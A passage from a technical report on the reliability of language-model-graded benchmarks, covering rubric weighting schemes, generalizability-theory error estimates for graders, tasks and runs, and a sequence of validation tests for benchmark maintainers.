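On RM-Chat, the choice of grader changed accuracy by 9.6 points, while the choice of weighting model changed it by 1.3. On JudgeBench, the differences were 22.3 and 0.6 points. A benchmark designer who can use only one strong model should therefore use it to give the verdicts rather than to choose the weights.

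GPT-4.1-mini accounts for much of this difference. As a grader it had the lowest accuracy on all six benchmarks, but as a weighting model it stayed within two points of the best. Without it, graders and weighting models have about the same range on Precise-IF. On RM-Chat and JudgeBench, the choice of grader still mattered much more than the choice of weighting model.

The pairwise weights beat equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and grader. The exception was GPT-4.1-mini on ResearchQA, where accuracy fell from 0.583 to 0.580. The 30 combinations aren't independent tests, since they share the same answers and weights.

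Two weighting models can be similarly accurate but produce different rankings, and their weights may not be repeatable. If each model picks the labelled answer 76% of the time, they could disagree on as many as 48% of pairs.

### Weighting by correlation

Shen and colleagues derive weights from the verdicts instead of asking a model what matters. They start from a limit on the chance that the rubric prefers the worse answer. In simplified form it is

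$$\Pr(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

where $\mu$ describes how well each criterion separates better answers from worse ones and $\Sigma$ describes how the errors in the criteria vary together. Weight on an informative criterion increases the numerator. Overlapping criteria tend to make the same errors, which increases the denominator.

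Finding the best weights would require labelled answers to estimate $\mu$. Shen and colleagues estimate only $\Sigma$, from unlabelled answers, and set the weights in proportion to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This is the same as removing the correlations between criteria and then weighting the results equally. Suppose two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.8, the third is unrelated to them, and all have the same variance. The overlapping criteria get about 0.30 each and the third gets 0.40.

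The correction is only partial. If the first two were exact duplicates, they would still get about 0.59 of the weight together, whereas counting the shared quality once would give it 0.50. Even so, these weights beat direct ones for both graders that Shen and colleagues tried. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose to 73.3% on JudgeBench and 73.7% on the human preferences.

Their explanation is that direct weights work well when one criterion clearly matters most and the model can identify it. On open-ended tasks, good and bad answers usually differ on many criteria, so avoiding double counting helps more.

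Yang and colleagues object that the method ignores how important each criterion is. Two essential criteria can be correlated because good answers usually meet both, and the formula would still reduce their weights. The correlations may also come from a halo effect in the grader. Benchmarks face a practical problem too, because the weights depend on which answers were used to estimate them. Re-estimating them when a new system is added could change the scores of older systems, unless the maintainers stored the original weights.

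### Weighting by confidence in the verdict

Pan and colleagues give less weight to verdicts that change when the prompt is reworded. The grader checks each criterion at temperature zero under six prompts that mean the same thing. If five of the six verdicts are "met", the vote share is 5/6 and the final verdict is "met".

To turn the vote into a weight, they use about 2,000 verdicts with known correct labels. For each one, they calculate the distance $s_i$ between the vote share and the correct label, which is 1 for met and 0 for unmet. A new verdict's weight before normalisation is

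$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N + 1}$$

where $s$ is the distance between the new vote share and the new majority verdict, and $N$ is the number of labelled verdicts. This is a p-value from conformal prediction, a method that judges a new result by its rank among known ones. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 labelled distances are at least 1/6. A unanimous vote then gets a weight of 1, and a vote of five to one gets only about 0.2.

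If the labelled verdicts are representative of the new ones, the method mathematically guarantees that the chance of a verdict being correct and also getting a weight of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The same holds for any other threshold, with the maximum chance equal to the threshold. The method does not guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights, and if a grader makes the same mistake under all six prompts, the mistake gets full weight.

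Pan and colleagues tested three graders on five benchmarks. The method beat equal weights in all 15 cases, by 1.5 to 13.4 points, with an average gain of 4.7 points. Part of the gain came from using six verdicts instead of one, since majority votes with equal weights gained 1.2 points on average.

These gains are larger than those from the importance weights, but using the method to rank systems is risky because the weights depend on the answer being graded. Suppose answer A meets the first two of three criteria, each by a vote of five to one, and fails the third unanimously. Answer B meets only the first, unanimously, and fails the other two by five to one. With the weights above, A scores 0.29 and B scores 0.71, even though A meets every criterion that B meets and one more.

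Confidence is also different from importance. A grader can usually check a word limit more reliably than the quality of an argument, so weights based on confidence would tend to favour formatting over analysis. In *Autorubric*, the two graders agreed especially poorly on the core criteria for the top-ranked system, with a kappa of 0.314. Those criteria had the highest weights, but a scheme based on confidence could lower them.

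### When equal weights are the safer choice

Even a model with good judgment can choose weights that are worse than equal ones if its choices vary enough. Suppose RACE's sample weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 were exactly right for a task. Equal weights would then have a root-mean-square error of 0.08. Based on the image-comparison rubrics, a single weight seems to vary between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so one draw would be slightly worse than equal weights on average. The average of five draws would have an error of 0.04, half that of equal weights, if the model had no steady bias.

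Equal weights are better when the right weights are nearly equal, or when the model's weights vary a lot between draws and the benchmark uses only one draw.

Equal weights don't give every criterion equal influence, but forcing equal influence can make scores worse. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* used correct labels to rescale the scores so that meeting any criterion raised the total by the same amount on average. With Mistral-7B as grader, this reduced the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. One reason is that when the grader barely separates good answers from bad on a criterion, rescaling that criterion's scores also magnifies their noise.

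A compromise is to fix unequal weights for each type of task. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents to use software tools safely, scoring them on tool choice, tool inputs, the final response and helpfulness. It uses one set of weights for harmless requests and others for sensitive and harmful ones, chosen based on experiments. Fixing the weights keeps the scoring reproducible while letting safety count for more when a request is dangerous. A research benchmark could similarly fix separate weights for market analyses and literature surveys.

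Other evidence suggests that weights should come after more basic improvements to the rubric. In training experiments, *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gave hard rules and general principles the same weight and concluded that distinguishing between them had some value but wasn't a dominant factor. On RubricBench, Pan and colleagues found that replacing human-checked criteria with a model's criteria, under equal weights, lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points, to between 50% and 56%. Confidence weights recovered only 1.1 to 1.4 points.

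## How many runs, graders and tasks does a dependable ranking need?

Benchmark designers can spend their grading budget on more tasks, more graders or repeat runs, and each reduces a different part of the error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced in 1963, predicts how much each would help. A first study measures how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Researchers then use those amounts, called variance components, to calculate the error of designs they haven't run.

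### Splitting up the variation

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models graded the same 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Differences among the essays and their prompts accounted for 60.2% of the variance in scores, and differences in how strict the graders were accounted for 16.7%. Another 15.3% came from graders being harsher or more lenient than usual on a particular essay or prompt, and 7.8% came from differences between repeat gradings.

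As in the earlier comparison of graders, differences in strictness don't affect the ranking when the same graders mark every essay. With one grader and one run, differences between essays account for 60.2/(60.2 + 15.3 + 7.8), or 0.72, of the remaining variance. Unlimited regrading by the same model would remove only the 7.8 that comes from variation between runs, raising the share to 0.80. Using one run from each of two graders halves both error terms and raises it to 0.84. Neither change makes the scores more accurate, and each grader's correlation with the human scores was only 0.47 to 0.56.

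In a benchmark, the systems take the place of the essays. Write $s$ for a system, $t$ for a task, $j$ for a grader (or judge) and $r$ for a run. A score is then

$$X_{stjr} = \mu + a_s + a_t + a_j + a_{st} + a_{sj} + a_{tj} + a_{stj} + e_{stjr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. The terms $a_s$, $a_t$ and $a_j$ describe how good the system is, how easy the task is and how lenient the grader is. The interaction $a_{st}$ is a system's particular strength on one task, and $a_{sj}$ is a grader's consistent favour or disfavour towards one system. The term $a_{tj}$ covers a grader who is strict on one task with every system, while $a_{stj}$ covers a grader's particular reaction to one system's answer on one task. The last term, $e_{stjr}$, is whatever changes between runs. Each term has its own variance component, such as $\sigma^2_{sj}$.

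Three of these terms, $a_t$, $a_j$ and $a_{tj}$, cancel when two systems face the same tasks and graders, because they are the same for both systems. They matter when someone compares a score with a fixed pass mark or with last year's leaderboard. *Medical education assessment* calls the error in a ranking "relative error" and the error in the scores themselves "absolute error".

A "run" here means grading the same answer again with the same rubric and weights. A benchmark could also ask the system for a new answer, which caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as regrading in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026). Gerek and colleagues point out that a new rubric also adds variance, because it contains a different sample of requirements.

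### Predicting the error of a design

With $n_t$ tasks, $n_j$ graders and $n_r$ runs, the error variance in a system's average score, for the purpose of ranking, is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{st}}{n_t} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{stj}}{n_t n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_j n_r}$$

Adding tasks reduces every term except the second. If a grader scores one system half a point too high on every task, averaging over a thousand tasks leaves that error unchanged. Only adding graders that favour different systems can reduce it.

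The generalizability coefficient, or reliability, is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_\delta}$$

With one grader, the ranking's reliability cannot exceed $\sigma^2_s/(\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{sj})$, no matter how many tasks are added. Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.8 as the minimum for a dependable ranking.

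The smallest detectable difference expresses the same error in points:

$$\mathrm{MDD}_{95} = 1.96\sqrt{2\,\sigma^2_\delta}$$

The 2 appears because both systems' scores contain error. An observed gap larger than this threshold is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A real difference exactly as large as the threshold would pass the test only about half the time. To be detected 80% of the time, a real difference must be about 43% larger than the threshold.

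### The single-grader ceiling in practice

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated these components from 350,000 judgments. Nine graders each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 (a benchmark of 805 instructions) and a set Anand selected because systems' answers to it differed widely in quality. On the three public benchmarks, the answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt settings each).

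The nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an older model and a second copy of one model from a different provider. Anand therefore treats the six current models as the main panel. The table shows how many graders are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 tasks and three runs. It also shows the smallest difference that one of the nine graders can detect with 30 tasks and one run.

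| Questions | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six graders | Graders needed, from nine | Graders needed, from six | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |

Every panel has a ceiling, but its height depends heavily on which graders are in the panel. With current models, a single grader can reach 0.8 on three of the four sets. The estimates are also imprecise. For MT-Bench with six graders, the 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the ceiling could be above or below 0.8.

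Anand concludes that benchmarks should add graders before adding tasks. The MT-Bench figures only partly support this. The figures for all nine graders imply variance components of about 0.044 for systems, 0.286 for system by task, 0.029 for system by grader, 0.267 for the three-way interaction and 0.12 for runs. With one grader and 30 tasks, the error variance is therefore 0.052, and more than half of it comes from the system-by-grader term. Using all 80 MT-Bench tasks lowers the smallest detectable difference from 0.63 to 0.54, and unlimited tasks would lower it only to 0.47.

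But the figure of 25 graders is so high largely because the calculation stops at 30 tasks. The system-by-task term is then 0.286/30, or 0.0095, and reliability cannot exceed 0.82 however many graders mark the answers. With all 80 tasks, the same components imply that about five graders would be enough. When either tasks or graders are scarce, adding more of the other raises reliability only up to a limit.

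In Anand's budget calculations for MT-Bench, the best split of 120 grading calls per system is 30 tasks and 4 graders. For 360 calls it is 60 tasks and 6 graders, and for 1,080 it is 108 tasks and 10 graders. One run is best in every case because a repeat uses a call that could have gone to a new task or grader. These calculations don't include the cost of producing the answers. In a research benchmark, each extra task requires a long report from every system, so adding graders is better value than adding tasks.

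Reliability can also be high because the systems being compared differ widely. The 42 systems ranged from 2024 models to current ones. When Anand kept only ten recent frontier models, the share of score variance due to differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets. Adjacent systems in the top ten were only 0.010 to 0.013 points apart, and a single grader would misorder such a pair 45% to 49% of the time.

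All of these figures come from one holistic rubric, under which each grader gave a single overall score and did not choose explicit weights. If graders implicitly weight qualities differently, as the inferred weights in *JudgeProfile* suggest, the system-by-grader term probably already includes some of that difference, but these results don't show how much.

### When is grader disagreement an error?

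The ceiling applies if the grader is treated as one of many that the benchmark could have used. A benchmark could instead define its score as the rating GPT-5.5 gives. Any consistent tendency of GPT-5.5 to rate one system higher would then be part of what the benchmark measures, and the ceiling would disappear. But the ranking would support a narrower claim, which would stop applying when the maintainers changed the grader, as DeepResearch Bench's maintainers did in May 2026.

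Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, also found that reliability depends on what is being ranked. They studied scaffolds, the software through which a model uses tools. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, and on the benchmark where it was lowest, from 0.148 to 0.153.

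Treating tasks as fixed inflates reliability in the same way. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had seven models grade Chinese writing by 30 students. On a single email task, the average correlation between two graders was about 0.65. When the calculation also allowed for a different email task, the reliability of one grader fell to 0.29. Graders can agree closely on a set of answers even when those answers poorly predict how the same writers would do on another task.

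The formula also divides grader error by the number of graders, which works only for errors that differ between graders. Anand checked this for such errors by averaging random groups of two or three graders, and the remaining system-by-grader variance was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value. A mistake that all the graders make is instead counted in $\sigma^2_s$, as if it were a real difference between systems.

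If the errors of $k$ graders have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent graders. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine graders on three language-inference datasets and found the equivalent of 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. Five graders provided about 90% of the benefit of nine. *RoPoLL* (2026) estimates an even lower limit of 1.4 to 2.0, based on correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between graders.

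Adding a grader can make scores less reliable. When Song and colleagues averaged the scores of one human and one model on the email tasks, adding a second model lowered the reliability. Each grader counted equally, so the human's share of the score dropped from a half to a third. The formula would have predicted an improvement because it assumes that graders are interchangeable.

### A better question can replace extra graders

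Anand also regraded MT-Bench with the benchmark's own prompt, its 1-to-10 scale and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, questions and eight graders, the share of variance due to the systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The single-grader ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.8 at 30 tasks fell from 18 to 3. Because the prompt, scale and references changed together, the comparison does not show which change helped.

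The references are a likely cause. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. The answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, the graders' strictness for 0.2% and the interaction between answer and grader for 4.3%. Lin then removed the scoring criteria from twelve of the questions but kept the official answers, and the intraclass correlation barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.888. It fell to 0.628 without the official answers.

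A research report has no official answer. RACE gives the grader a reference report, but another AI system wrote it, and a good report may take a different approach. Lin's figures therefore show what is possible when the task has a known answer, and we should expect more disagreement in a benchmark of open-ended reports.

Asking graders which of two answers is better worked best. In a smaller experiment, Anand had four graders compare twelve systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 questions. The graders saw each pair in both orders, twice. For the eleven systems with complete data, the single-grader ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Without the 2023 models, it was still at least 0.954.

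In pairwise grading, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so it doesn't cancel out. The 8.6-point advantage was also larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. Showing every pair in both orders removes the average advantage but requires twice as many gradings. Even then, the smallest detectable difference for one grader was 19.1 points with 30 questions and 10.1 points with 500, because a win or a loss carries little information.

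When the grader gives an overall preference, it also leaves its weights unstated. A benchmark that needs separate scores for depth and readability could collect a preference on each, but Anand did not test this.

### Cached answers and missing details

Anand's repeat runs nearly failed because the service that passed requests to the models stored earlier responses and returned them. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies of the first response, and the run component came out as zero. Anand noticed because the copies had the same response identifier. The same fault would invalidate a test of weights, because 20 requests for new weights would return one set 20 times and make the weighting model look perfectly consistent.

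Readers usually can't check for such problems. Anand drew 320 papers from a list of 628 published between 2024 and 2026, and found 227 that compared systems using a language-model grader. (A table caption gives the number as 92, but the text repeatedly uses 227.)

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The name of the grader | 91.2% |
| The number of evaluation items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
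| The exact version of the grader | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of the order of answers | 15.9% |

A model did this coding. A person also coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's codes. The two agreed almost perfectly on whether a paper stated that it had repeated the evaluation (kappa 0.89), but much less on whether it gave an exact version (0.45), so the figure for exact versions is rough. The share for repeated evaluation is probably too high, because it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order of the answers.

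The improvements in these papers were often small, with a median of 0.28 points among the 60 that Anand could convert to a 0-to-5 scale. All 17 of those on MT-Bench were below 0.54 points, the smallest detectable difference for its 80 questions. That threshold comes from Anand's general rubric and nine-grader panel, and a paper's own setup might detect smaller differences. A small difference may also still be real. The paper's own grader may well reproduce it, but there is little reason to expect that another grader would.

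### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied a similar method to average scores. Messing's total evaluation error framework adds prompt wording and temperature as sources of variation. One test used 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three graders judged whether each response was safe.

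Differences between graders contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% came from graders reacting differently to the prompt's wording. Repeat runs contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many grading calls. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would require 120 times as many calls as the original and reduce the error by only about another 5%.

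These shares do not apply to rankings, because most of the 43.8% comes from differences in how strict graders are, and those cancel out in a ranking. Messing's model also leaves out the interaction between system and grader, which causes the ceiling. The result matters most for absolute claims, such as whether a model gives safe responses 95% of the time.

More data can make a confidence interval less reliable if the interval ignores variation between graders and prompts. Messing simulated 95% confidence intervals for comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, using one grader and one prompt for each interval. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the graders and prompts, because more data narrows the interval around the result for that one grader and prompt. Anand found that, for the same reason, the common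 practice of resampling only the tasks understated the margin of error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

### Statistics that can't isolate the grader

Some reliability statistics need only one grader and one run, but they are easy to misread, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with known correct verdicts on ten criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them, and on the 180 answers with usable output it was wrong on 4.72% of the criteria.

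The first statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the criteria in a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.522 for Claude's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Since a perfect grader would score about the same, the low value is not evidence that Claude is unreliable. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

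The other two statistics concern pass-or-fail decisions. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy measures whether an answer would get the same result on a different sample of criteria. A perfect grader scored 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index and 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy. Both statistics are legitimate, but neither is the chance that the grader's decision is correct.

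Data from one grader and one prompt contain no variation between graders, so no formula can recover it. A study can address this by varying the grader or its instructions, or by comparing the grader's verdicts with correct ones. Even then, a reliability ratio depends on how much the answers or systems differ. In Lin's data, the intraclass correlation was only 0.466 on six examination questions without a published rubric, because the answers had received nearly equal marks. The graders disagreed in points about as much on these questions as on the other multi-level ones. A benchmark should therefore publish its variance components or its smallest detectable difference next to any reliability figure.

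### Adding the weights to the formula

None of these studies estimated a component for grader-chosen weights. The following extension is derived from the weighted sum and has not been tested on data.

Suppose the criteria and verdicts stay fixed. On task $t$, a weighting model gives dimension $d$ the weight

$$W_{td} = \bar{W}_{td} + b_d + u_{td}$$

where $\bar{W}_{td}$ is the average over all the weighting models that the benchmark might have used, $b_d$ is this model's steady preference for the dimension, and $u_{td}$ is random variation in the draw. Let $g_{td}$ be system A's score minus system B's on that dimension. Over $n_t$ tasks, the choice of weights changes A's average lead by

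$$\Delta L = \sum_d b_d\, \bar{g}_d + \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_t \sum_d u_{td}\, g_{td}$$

where $\bar{g}_d$ is A's average lead on dimension $d$. If the draws are independent, the second part shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_t}$. The first part doesn't shrink at all.

Suppose that on every task A leads B by one point on depth and trails by one on readability. If a typical draw moves 0.09 of the weight between the two criteria, the lead changes by 0.18 points on one task, but the average lead over 100 tasks changes by only 0.018. A steady preference that moves 0.05 of the weight changes the average lead by 0.10 points, whether there are 100 tasks or 10,000. The preference matters less if A is stronger on depth in some tasks and B in others, because $\bar{g}_d$ is then closer to zero.

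Write $\sigma^2_b$ for the variance that steady preferences add to systems' relative scores and $\sigma^2_u$ for the variance from a single random draw. With $n_w$ weighting models and $T$ averaged draws per task, the error formula gains two terms:

$$\sigma^2_{\delta,\text{new}} = \sigma^2_\delta + \frac{\sigma^2_b}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma^2_u}{n_t\, n_w\, T}$$

The new terms don't depend on the number of runs, because regrading with stored weights repeats any errors in those weights. They don't depend on the number of graders either, unless each grader supplies its own weights. If a benchmark adds graders but keeps one model's stored weights, that model's preferences still affect the scores.

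The formula assumes that errors in the weights and verdicts are unrelated. If they reinforce each other, as they did for grader B in the earlier crossed example, the true error is larger than the formula gives. A weighting model might also misjudge the same task in every draw, an error that averages out over more tasks but not over more draws.

This worked example uses a ten-point scale and invented components: 0.50 for systems, 1.00 for system by task, 0.04 for system by grader, 0.60 for the three-way interaction, 0.40 for runs, 0.01 for steady preferences and 0.03 for a single weight draw. The first row of the table has 100 tasks and one of everything else, and each later row is labeled with what changes from the first.

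| Design | Error variance | Smallest detectable difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one of everything else | 0.0703 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Five weight draws per task | 0.0701 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Three grading runs | 0.0676 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 400 tasks | 0.0551 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Three graders, one weighting model | 0.0370 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Three graders, three weighting models | 0.0301 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

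Extra weight draws barely reduce the error here, because averaging over 100 tasks has already removed most of the random variation. They would help more with a benchmark of ten tasks, or for a developer who cares about the score of a single report. The steady preference contributes 0.0100 to the error in the first row, over 30 times as much as the random draws. Only adding more weighting models reduces that contribution.

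Every design in the table meets the usual reliability standard of 0.8. But if the systems' scores were closer together, with a variance of 0.02 instead of 0.50, and the other components stayed the same, the first design's reliability would be 0.22. Its smallest detectable difference would still be 0.73 points.

To detect a difference of 0.3 points, the error variance must fall to about 0.0117. Four graders that set their own weights could not reach this with any number of tasks, because the variance that more tasks cannot reduce is 0.05/4, or 0.0125. Five would need about 700 tasks, and ten would need about 165.

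Fixed equal weights would remove both new terms. With three graders and 100 tasks, the smallest detectable difference would fall to 0.45. This gain comes from holding the weights constant, so it would be just as large if equal weights were wrong for the task. An error in fixed weights is the same in every run and for every grader, so it would not appear in any of the variance components.

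## How should such a benchmark be tested before it is trusted?

Running a benchmark again can't reveal an error that recurs in every run. In 2026, three studies compared graders' consistency with their accuracy, and all three found that high consistency was weak evidence of accuracy.

### Consistent graders can still be wrong

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small language model answer 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two graders, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

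LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human averages. Anyone who chose between them by repeatability would have picked the less accurate grader, since LLaMA missed the human average by 28 points on average, compared with 19 for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the low correlations, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Both graders are small, older models, and current ones should do better.

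In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 graders from nine providers choose the better of two answers, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They showed pairs in both orders, so a grader with no preference for a position should pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points away.

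Agreement between different graders can mislead too. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split rubrics into 75 sub-criteria and had five graders from three providers apply them. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of the sub-criteria on which the graders disagreed most and, as a control, 23 others chosen at random.

On the news summaries in SummEval, rewriting the disputed sub-criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha among the graders by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Kendall's tau with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). The random rewrites barely affected agreement among the graders, but the resulting scores matched the experts slightly better than those from the targeted rewrites (0.516 against 0.494), a difference that could be due to chance. On two sets of conversations, one medical, the targeted rewrites produced no clear change in either kind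 of agreement.

Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting model had no information about which meaning of an ambiguous criterion the human raters intended. It could therefore lead all five graders to the same wrong interpretation. Weights carry the same risk, because a prompt that makes several models choose similar weights may only make them share a mistake.

### Seven tests in order

Testing should start with a quick check of the grader and its software. Han and Kim gave each grader 30 made-up answers, half clearly good and half clearly bad. One criterion was meant to pass only responses that asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response failed this criterion but then marked it as met, and GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict. Repeat runs might never have exposed this error, and comparing the two graders would not have exposed it either, because they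 agreed. In another check, the researchers found that one provider's batch service did not follow the required output format in any of 20 test requests, although the format worked when they sent requests individually.

The main tests then add one source of variation at a time. Benchmark maintainers should save every criterion, weight and verdict, because the later tests reuse them.

1. Grade the same answers again with the same criteria and weights. Any change in the scores then comes from the verdicts. If the grader sees two reports at once, as in RACE, half the runs should swap their order. The maintainers should publish the standard deviation of a single answer's score and of each system's average, along with the share of system pairs that change order between runs.

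2. Redraw only the weights and apply them to the saved verdicts, as in the experiment proposed earlier for DeepResearch Bench. Each draw that covers every task produces a complete alternative leaderboard, which shows how much the ranking depends on chance in the weights. The statistics to publish are the standard deviation of the gap between each pair of systems and the share of draws that reverse it.

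3. Regenerate the whole rubric and grade the answers again. This detects how much the scores depend on which rubric the model happened to write. The statistics are the same as for repeat grading. Recalculating the old and new scores with equal weights costs nothing and helps to find the cause. If the scores still differ as much, the weights probably aren't responsible.

4. Cross the weighting models with the models that give the verdicts, as in the grid described earlier. This detects steady preferences, which repeated draws from one model can't reveal. The maintainers should publish Kendall's tau for a change of weights and for a change of verdicts, and the interaction between the two.

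5. Recompute the ranking under equal weights and under random weights. This detects how far the ranking depends on having these particular weights. The statistics are tau with the equal-weight ranking and the range of ranks that each system reaches under random weights.

6. Leave out one grader at a time, removing both its verdicts and its weights, and rank the systems by the average of the rest. This detects a ranking that depends on a single model. The maintainers should publish the largest change in any system's rank and name the grader whose removal caused it. Messing used the same idea on the variance in safety ratings. The terms involving graders made up 73% of it with all three graders and 68% to 83% after removing any one, so no single grader was responsible.

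7. Compare the scores with human ratings of held-out answers, meaning answers that nobody used to write the rubric, tune the prompts or choose the grader. This is the only one of the seven tests that can detect a mistake all the graders share. The main statistic is the share of answer pairs on which the benchmark and the human raters prefer the same answer. The maintainers should publish it for both the chosen weights and equal weights, and also report how often the raters agree with one another.

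Each statistic needs a confidence interval. Han and Kim calculated theirs by resampling whole articles and conversations 10,000 times, because ratings of several summaries of one article aren't independent. Benchmark designers should resample whole tasks for the same reason. For the human comparison, 100 independent pairs with 70% agreement give an interval of about ±9 percentage points, and 500 pairs narrow it to about ±4.

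### Setting a pass mark

A fixed minimum for graders, such as a kappa of 0.5 with human or reference labels, is harder to meet on some benchmarks than on others because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what their labels measure. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders, of which one would meet that minimum on MT-Bench, 13 on JudgeBench and all 21 on RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Raw agreement is no easier to interpret, since about 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48.

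The one fixed limit Norman and colleagues propose is that a grader with a reliability above 0.95 should also have a position bias below 0.10. DeepSeek V3.2 was just inside the limit with a bias of 0.094, meaning that one position won about 59% of the time. A bias of that size might matter little in a benchmark that shows every pair in both orders, but it could decide close comparisons in one that doesn't.

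A pass mark is easier to defend if it follows from what the benchmark claims to detect. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest real gap between two systems that the benchmark should detect 80% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the standard error of the measured gap must satisfy

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} \le \frac{\Delta}{1.96 + 0.84} = \frac{\Delta}{2.8}$$

This standard error has to include variation from tasks, graders, runs and weights.

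Suppose a benchmark with 50 tasks is meant to detect a gap of 2 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error of the measured gap can then be at most 0.71, which is a variance of 0.51. If the gap between two systems typically varies by 4 points from task to task, the choice of tasks contributes 4²/50, or 0.32, to that variance. That leaves 0.19 for everything else. The maintainers might allow 0.05 of this for the weights, in which case the standard deviation of the gap across redrawn weights can be at most 0.22 points.

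The allowance of 0.05 is a judgment, but readers can see it and work out the effect of a different one. A benchmark that misses its target can still support a weaker claim. If its total standard error turns out to be 1 point, it can support a claim to detect gaps of 2.8 points, with smaller gaps reported as ties.

Passing also requires enough data. Han and Kim point out that their failure to detect a change isn't evidence that nothing changed. Likewise, a ranking that stays the same under a few new sets of weights isn't evidence that it is stable. If the results are roughly normal, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from 20 draws extends to 1.46 times the measured value, so the measured value must be below about 0.15 to show that the true one is below 0.22. With five draws, it would have to be below 0.08. A pair that never changes order in 20 draws could still have a reversal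 rate as high as 14%.

### A worked design

A benchmark might have 8 systems, 50 tasks and 400 reports, with three models that each grade the reports and choose the weights. Each model grades every report three times and draws 20 sets of weights per task. A single call either grades one report on all its criteria or returns one full set of weights for a task.

| Test | Calculation | Model calls |
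|---|---|---|
| Repeat the verdicts | 400 reports × 3 graders × 3 runs | 3,600 |
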